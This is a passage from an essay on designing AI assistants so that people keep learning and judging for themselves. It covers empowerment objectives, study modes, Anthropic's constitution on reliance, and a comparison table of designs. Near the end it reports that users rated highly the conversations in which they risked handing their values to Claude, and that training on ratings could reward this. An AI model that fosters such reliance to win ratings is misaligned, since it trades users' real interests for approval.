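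This could help with the problem that Dieckow and Murena identified, in which good advice leaves people worse off if they follow only part of it. But only the assistant learns in the simulation. The user's preferences and ability to evaluate changes stay fixed. A newcomer who has read ten leases will find the eleventh easier, and an assistant that ignored this would suggest changes that are still too small. If it also measured difference from the newcomer's current habits, it might keep suggesting places much like the noodle bar.

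### Widening what people can do

Some researchers train assistants to increase users' empowerment instead of guessing what users want. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. If someone can reliably bring about any of N outcomes, their empowerment is log₂ N bits. A newcomer who can get a table at any of four restaurants has 2 bits, and one who can choose among eight has 3. If the assistant books the noodle bar whatever the newcomer says, the newcomer has 0 bits.

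Du and colleagues proposed this goal for assistants in *AvE* (2020) because an assistant can pursue it without knowing what the person is trying to do. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming. Its assistant writes the predictable parts of the code and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants usually preferred it to a more conventional assistant. The design leaves people the decisions from which they might learn most, but the participants' preference doesn't show whether they learned anything.

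Whether empowerment rewards learning depends on when someone measures it. While the assistant is present, its abilities count as the user's, so an assistant that can book any of 1,000 restaurants gives a newcomer almost 10 bits of empowerment without teaching them anything. Skills count once the assistant has gone, because a newcomer who has learned to negotiate a lease can get terms they couldn't have got before.

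Even then, self-knowledge wouldn't count toward empowerment, which measures only what a person could bring about. Someone who knows they love Ethiopian food will choose restaurants better than someone who has no idea what they like, but both can book the same ones. A designer who wanted people to learn their tastes would have to add that to the goal separately. Empowerment does at least discourage an assistant from closing off options while the newcomer is still finding out what they want, which is close to one of the limits that Kanwal and Tran propose.

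### Study modes and company rules

AI companies have released simpler versions of some of these ideas. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which leads users through a problem with questions and hints instead of just giving the answer. Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's learning mode work similarly. Users can turn ChatGPT's study mode off in the middle of a conversation, so a student who gets tired of the questions can easily get the solution instead.

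The best evidence for such a mode is the trial in Sierra Leone, where pupils who used Guided Learning in class did better on an unaided test. But the other classes had their usual lessons rather than ordinary Gemini, so the trial doesn't show how much the mode contributed. Teachers also ran the sessions, which left pupils less free to switch to something easier. Two similar assistants, the structured programming tutor and the guided tutor in Turkey, produced no clear gain over working without AI, and the evidence from all three concerns skill.

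Anthropic also addresses reliance in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should act differently if they have said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't good for them. The constitution also says Claude should not encourage reliance or heavy use that isn't in the person's real interest.

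The rule is sensible but hard to apply to the newcomer, who has probably never said whether they want to get better at choosing restaurants and may not have thought about it. Claude would have to guess what they would endorse on reflection, and they may not have formed that preference either. The constitution also describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and only testing users without Claude's help could show whether they learn more as a result.

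### The designs compared

| Design | What the person still gets to do | What researchers tested | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding or waiting before seeing advice | Form their own view | Judgment, with the AI present | Time, and a more complex tool |
| Starting alone and getting AI late | Read and compare the evidence | Judgment, memory of the documents, and skill in a mathematics test | Worse results when time is short |
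| Questions about the AI's plan | Notice what the plan assumes | Judgment of the AI's work | Extra questions before each approval |
| Help chosen by reinforcement learning | Practise with less help where this seems useful | Judgment, including an unaided test | Sometimes a worse decision now |
| Examples and explanations while shopping | Discover or form preferences | Preferences, mostly with simulated shoppers | More to read |
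| Suggestions that are easy to evaluate | Make an informed choice | Fixed preferences of simulated users | Smaller improvements at each step |
| Empowerment | Make the important decisions | Performance and liking, with the assistant present | More decisions to make |
| Study modes | Work through the problem | Skill, in a few unaided tests | Slower answers |

Researchers have tested what people learned from three of these designs. Starting alone helped the mathematics students in the experiment by Kumar and others, but results were mixed for reinforcement learning and study modes. No design here has been shown to help people know their own preferences when they are tested without AI assistance.

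### Who decides when to help less

A good tutor gives less help as the learner improves, but someone using an assistant at home has no teacher to decide when to reduce the help. Learners could decide for themselves, although people who control their own help often use it badly. The assistant could also decide, by occasionally checking what they can do alone. For example, an assistant helping a newcomer learn local rents might ask them to guess every tenth rent, and stop volunteering rents once their guesses were usually within 5%. The help would then depend on how well the newcomer was doing, whereas a fixed schedule might remove help they still need.

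For restaurants, the assistant could check how well the newcomer predicts their own ratings. It would need to include unfamiliar places, and some of those dinners would be disappointing.

Even a reliable check doesn't settle whether the assistant should insist. An adult who asks for a restaurant table at eight hasn't agreed to be taught, and as Sunstein points out, forcing people to choose can be paternalistic. The objection is weaker if the newcomer sets the rule. They might tell the assistant to make them guess first about flats and jobs but just book trains and dentist appointments. Later, tired after work, they may want the answer about a flat immediately. The assistant could respect both wishes by waiting 30 seconds before it answers, which did about as well in the meal experiment as making people decide first. It could also charge a small price for each request. In the puzzle experiment,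 the higher price did no visible harm to learning.

Children are a different case, because adults already decide for them what to practise. A school can reasonably give pupils a tutor that withholds solutions, even if they would prefer one that doesn't. But pupils can open another chatbot on their phones unless the school also watches them work.

Switching could undo much of the benefit for adults too. Suppose that people who use an assistant that makes them think later solve 6 more problems in every 100 than people who use one that just answers. If a third of them switch to the assistant that just answers, and the switchers are typical, the average gain falls to 4. If the switchers would each have gained 10 and the others gain only 4, the average falls to about 2.7. The meal experiment gives some reason to worry about the second case, because the people who benefited most from forcing liked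 it less.

Companies therefore have a reason to offer the assistant that just answers. They see at once whether a user likes a reply, but what the user has learned to do unaided shows up later, when they aren't using the product. In the Claude study, users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed at risk of handing over their values, so a company that trained its models on ratings alone could increase that risk. A company might also lose a subscriber if its assistant taught the newcomer to choose restaurants well.

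Incentives differ when the buyer wants people to learn. A school pays for a tutor so that its pupils pass exams they take alone, and a hospital may want doctors who can still work when the software fails. These buyers could ask companies for the results of unaided tests before signing a contract. The newcomer has no bargaining power and no exam to show them what they have missed. The most they can easily do is choose a few Friday dinners themselves and see whether they enjoy them more than the assistant's choices.
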